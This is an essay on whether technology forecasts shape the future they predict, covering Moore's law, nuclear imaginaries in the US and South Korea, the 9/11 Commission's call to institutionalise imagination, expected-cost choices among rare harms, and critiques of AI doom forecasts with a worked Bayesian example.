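A shared schedule was useful because no company makes chips alone. A chip maker that wants to print smaller transistors in three years needs its suppliers to have new machines and materials ready by then. The suppliers will invest only if they expect enough customers, and a published target lets everyone aim for the same year. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his closest associates promoted Moore's law throughout the industry because Intel depended on other companies. They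 also set up the national and international roadmaps that guided the industry's research. Moore said that the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

The success of Moore's law is weak evidence that people can forecast technology by extending trends, because chip makers treated the law as a schedule and worked to meet it. Still, the schedule had to be physically achievable. If they had resolved to double the number of transistors every month, they would have failed.

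*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) gives reasons to doubt that the law was simply a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1965, Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. The prediction proved quite accurate, although Moore did not think anyone was planning their business around his forecasts even in 1975. The first decade is therefore better evidence for extrapolation than later ones. However, Moore had inside knowledge, because the last point on his 1965 graph was a chip his company had not yet released.

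In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time from one year to about two years, which cut the predicted increase over 20 years from about a million-fold to about a thousand-fold. Many writers later settled on 18 months, a figure that nobody Mollick asked could trace to its source. Moore's law looks more accurate than it was partly because people kept adjusting it under the same name.

Mollick also thinks that competition did much to maintain the pace in the early 1980s. American companies were late with the new generation of 64K memory chips because they had tried ambitious new techniques. A few years earlier, such delays could have held back the whole generation and slowed the trend. But Japanese companies had improved their existing designs instead, so they got their chips to market almost two years sooner and took most of the sales. Rivals can force a company to keep up whether or not anyone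 believes in Moore's law.

Hindcasts of dozens of products are better evidence of whether extrapolation works, because the makers of beer and polyester had no comparable roadmap.

Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, asks whether an older curve was also self-fulfilling. The curve tracked the speed of vehicles and pointed to spaceflight by 1957 and a Moon landing soon afterwards, when even enthusiasts expected to wait until about 2000. The Soviet engineers who launched Sputnik in 1957 are unlikely to have been following an American graph. But the Soviet and American governments were spending heavily to beat each other. People have hardly travelled any faster since the Apollo flights of 1969, and the curve could not have shown when the two governments would lose interest in the race.

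### When a shared vision narrows the choice

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a vision of a good future that a society shares and builds into its institutions and technology. In 2009 she and Sang-Hyun Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials mostly saw it as a danger that a responsible government had to contain, while South Korean leaders saw it as a way to develop the nation and make it more self-reliant.

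The United States and South Korea tended to ask different questions about nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, Americans argued about whether regulators could keep reactors safe, and power companies there ordered almost no new ones for decades. South Korea, which had opened its first commercial reactor in 1978, kept building more.

A dispute about nuclear waste in South Korea shows how an imagined future can narrow the choices a government considers. In 2003 the government chose an island in Buan county for a waste store, but months of protests by residents forced it to back down. In 2005 it offered 300 billion won to whichever community would take the less radioactive part of the waste. Several communities held votes, and Gyeongju won with almost 90 percent in favour. The government had reconsidered where to put the waste, but not whether the country should keep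 producing it.

A simpler explanation, however, is that South Korea imports nearly all its fuel, which is a good reason to want nuclear power whatever its leaders imagine, while the United States has plenty of coal and gas. Comparing two countries can't separate the effect of the vision from that of the fuel supply. The vision also didn't rule out other choices permanently. In 2017 a new president announced that South Korea would phase out nuclear power, though his successor reversed the policy in 2022.

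Most research on expectations has similar limits. Historians can learn from interviews and company papers that managers cited a forecast as their reason for a decision, which a chart of chip prices can't show. But researchers usually pick cases in which a vision seems to have mattered, so their studies can't show how often promises become obligations. They also can't show how fast chips would have improved if nobody had heard of Moore's law.

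In *The Future as Practice*, Alvial-Palavicino (2015) calls expectations "performative", meaning that they help create the technical fields they describe. The case studies make this credible. To measure how much the effect matters, researchers would have to compare technologies that had equally good prospects but attracted different amounts of excitement.

### The attack that officials had not thought through

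The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 reported in 2004 that the US government had failed in imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The commission recognised that some people had already thought of an airliner being used as a weapon. In 1994 Algerian hijackers had seized an Air France flight, reportedly intending to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, had worried about aircraft when preparing security for the 1996 Olympics. He told the commission that this concern came more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence warnings. Air defence planners had also considered hijacked aircraft, but assumed that they would come from abroad.

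According to the commission, analysts had never worked through such an attack from the attackers' side. If they had, they would have seen that the difficulty was finding people who were willing to die and could fly a large jet, and they could have treated flight training as a warning sign. In August 2001, agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member whose behaviour at a flight school had made his instructors suspicious, but the agents' superiors did not see what the case might mean.

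This was closer to what Arthur C. Clarke called a failure of nerve than to what he called a failure of imagination, because officials had many of the relevant facts but did not see what they implied.

The commission recommended making imagination a routine part of the work, and even bureaucratising it. It described a method that analysts had developed after the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
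2. Work out what signs would appear if someone were preparing the most dangerous kinds.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs.
4. Set up defences against the most dangerous kinds, or at least ways of getting an earlier warning.

Analysts can use a scenario to decide what to look for without believing it will happen, which avoids the mistake Nordmann describes. If they look carefully and find no signs of the scenario, they can lower their estimate of its likelihood.

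The 9/11 Commission wrote after the attack, so it already knew which attack to imagine. Before September 2001, analysts could also have written scenarios about truck bombs, poisoned water and hijacked ships, each with its own list of warning signs. The commission acknowledged the problem of hindsight, but an agency that routinely imagines attacks will produce far more scenarios than it can prepare for.

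### Choosing which harms to prepare for

One way to choose is to compare expected costs. Suppose a harm has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and preparing for it would prevent a fraction *r* of that loss. Preparation then saves *pLr* on average, and is worth buying if it costs less than that.

For example, suppose that a government can spend $20 million on preparing for a flood or for an attack with a weapon that nobody has built yet. The flood has a 20 percent chance of happening in the next ten years and would cost $2 billion. The attack would cost $100 billion. Either programme costs the full $20 million and would halve the loss. Preparing for the flood saves 0.2 × $2 billion × 0.5, or $200 million on average. The value of preparing for the attack depends on how likely it is:

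| Chance of the attack | Average saving | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $5 million | Don't prepare for it |
| 0.1% | $50 million | Prepare for the flood first, then for the attack if there is more money |
| 1% | $500 million | Prepare for the attack first |

As Roache's argument would suggest, the attack is worth preparing for if its probability is above 0.04 percent, or 1 in 2,500. But it should take priority over the flood only if its probability is above 0.4 percent. If the true figure is 0.1 percent and the government spends its only $20 million on the attack, it gives up $150 million of expected savings. Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, so a vivid story could easily lead to this mistake. Someone who treated the attack as certain would put the saving at $50 billion, far more than the expected saving from preparing for the flood.

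Nobody knows whether the chance of an attack with an unbuilt weapon is nearer to 0.01 percent or 1 percent. It is also hard to know whether the preparations would work. If the chance were 0.1 percent and they prevented 1 percent of the loss instead of half, they would save only $1 million on average. It may be better to start with cheap measures, such as watching for signs that someone is developing the weapon, or with spare hospital beds, which would help in many kinds of disaster.

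Multiplying a loss by its probability becomes less helpful as the imagined loss grows. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, more than many real disasters cause. If people can choose such small probabilities without evidence, whoever imagines the worst disaster will always win the argument.

### AI forecasts as exercises of power

O'Sullivan makes a similar complaint about AI forecasts in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025). He objects to reasoning in which a small chance of catastrophe outweighs the suffering of people alive today, and argues that predictions of superintelligence are a strategy for gaining power. In his view, company leaders who warn that AI could destroy humanity present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it, and draw attention away from harms such as the algorithmic surveillance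 of warehouse workers. He also thinks the predictions can be self-fulfilling, because they attract money and researchers that might otherwise have gone to other kinds of AI.

The last point fits Van Lente's account of how promises become duties. O'Sullivan's evidence that distant dangers dominate policy is weaker. One of his main examples is a US executive order that placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, eleven months before the essay appeared. O'Sullivan also says the people who warn most loudly are the ones building the technology. Some are, but Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

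In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (September 2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz responds to predictions such as a more than 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. She considers most such predictions delusions or disguised bids for power, and says they often contain "veiled orders". An executive who calls his product the most important in history wants people to buy it, and if they do, they help make the prediction true. Believing him uncritically therefore amounts to obeying in advance. She advises people to ask who is making a prediction, who benefits if others believe it, and what evidence supports it.

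These are good questions, but the answers do different jobs. Someone who benefits from a forecast may still be right. A speaker's interest makes the fact that they said it less informative, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose that a listener gives a 30 percent chance to very rapid progress in AI. An executive would predict it with a probability of 95 percent if it were coming, and 80 percent if it were not, because the prediction helps to raise money. After hearing the executive, the listener should believe in rapid progress with a probability of

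0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.34.

The prediction hardly changes the listener's estimate, as Véliz would wish, but it gives no reason to go below 30 percent. Lowering the estimate would require evidence about AI or about how often such executives have been right. Most forecasters without a product to sell underestimated how well AI would do on recent measures of its abilities.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) criticizes both forecasters and their arguments. He suggests that engineers who love science fiction may be insensitive to the real world, but this has no bearing on whether their forecasts are true. He also objects that Bostrom describes what a superintelligent program might do without explaining how one would come to exist. That omission is a gap in the argument, regardless of who makes it or why.

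Véliz's point about self-fulfilling predictions applies better to sales talk than to warnings. People may buy a product because they believe it will be everywhere, but they have a reason to stop it if they believe it will kill everyone. A warning can prevent what it predicts, and afterwards it is hard to tell whether it was needed. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the programmers prevented a disaster or the danger was always small.
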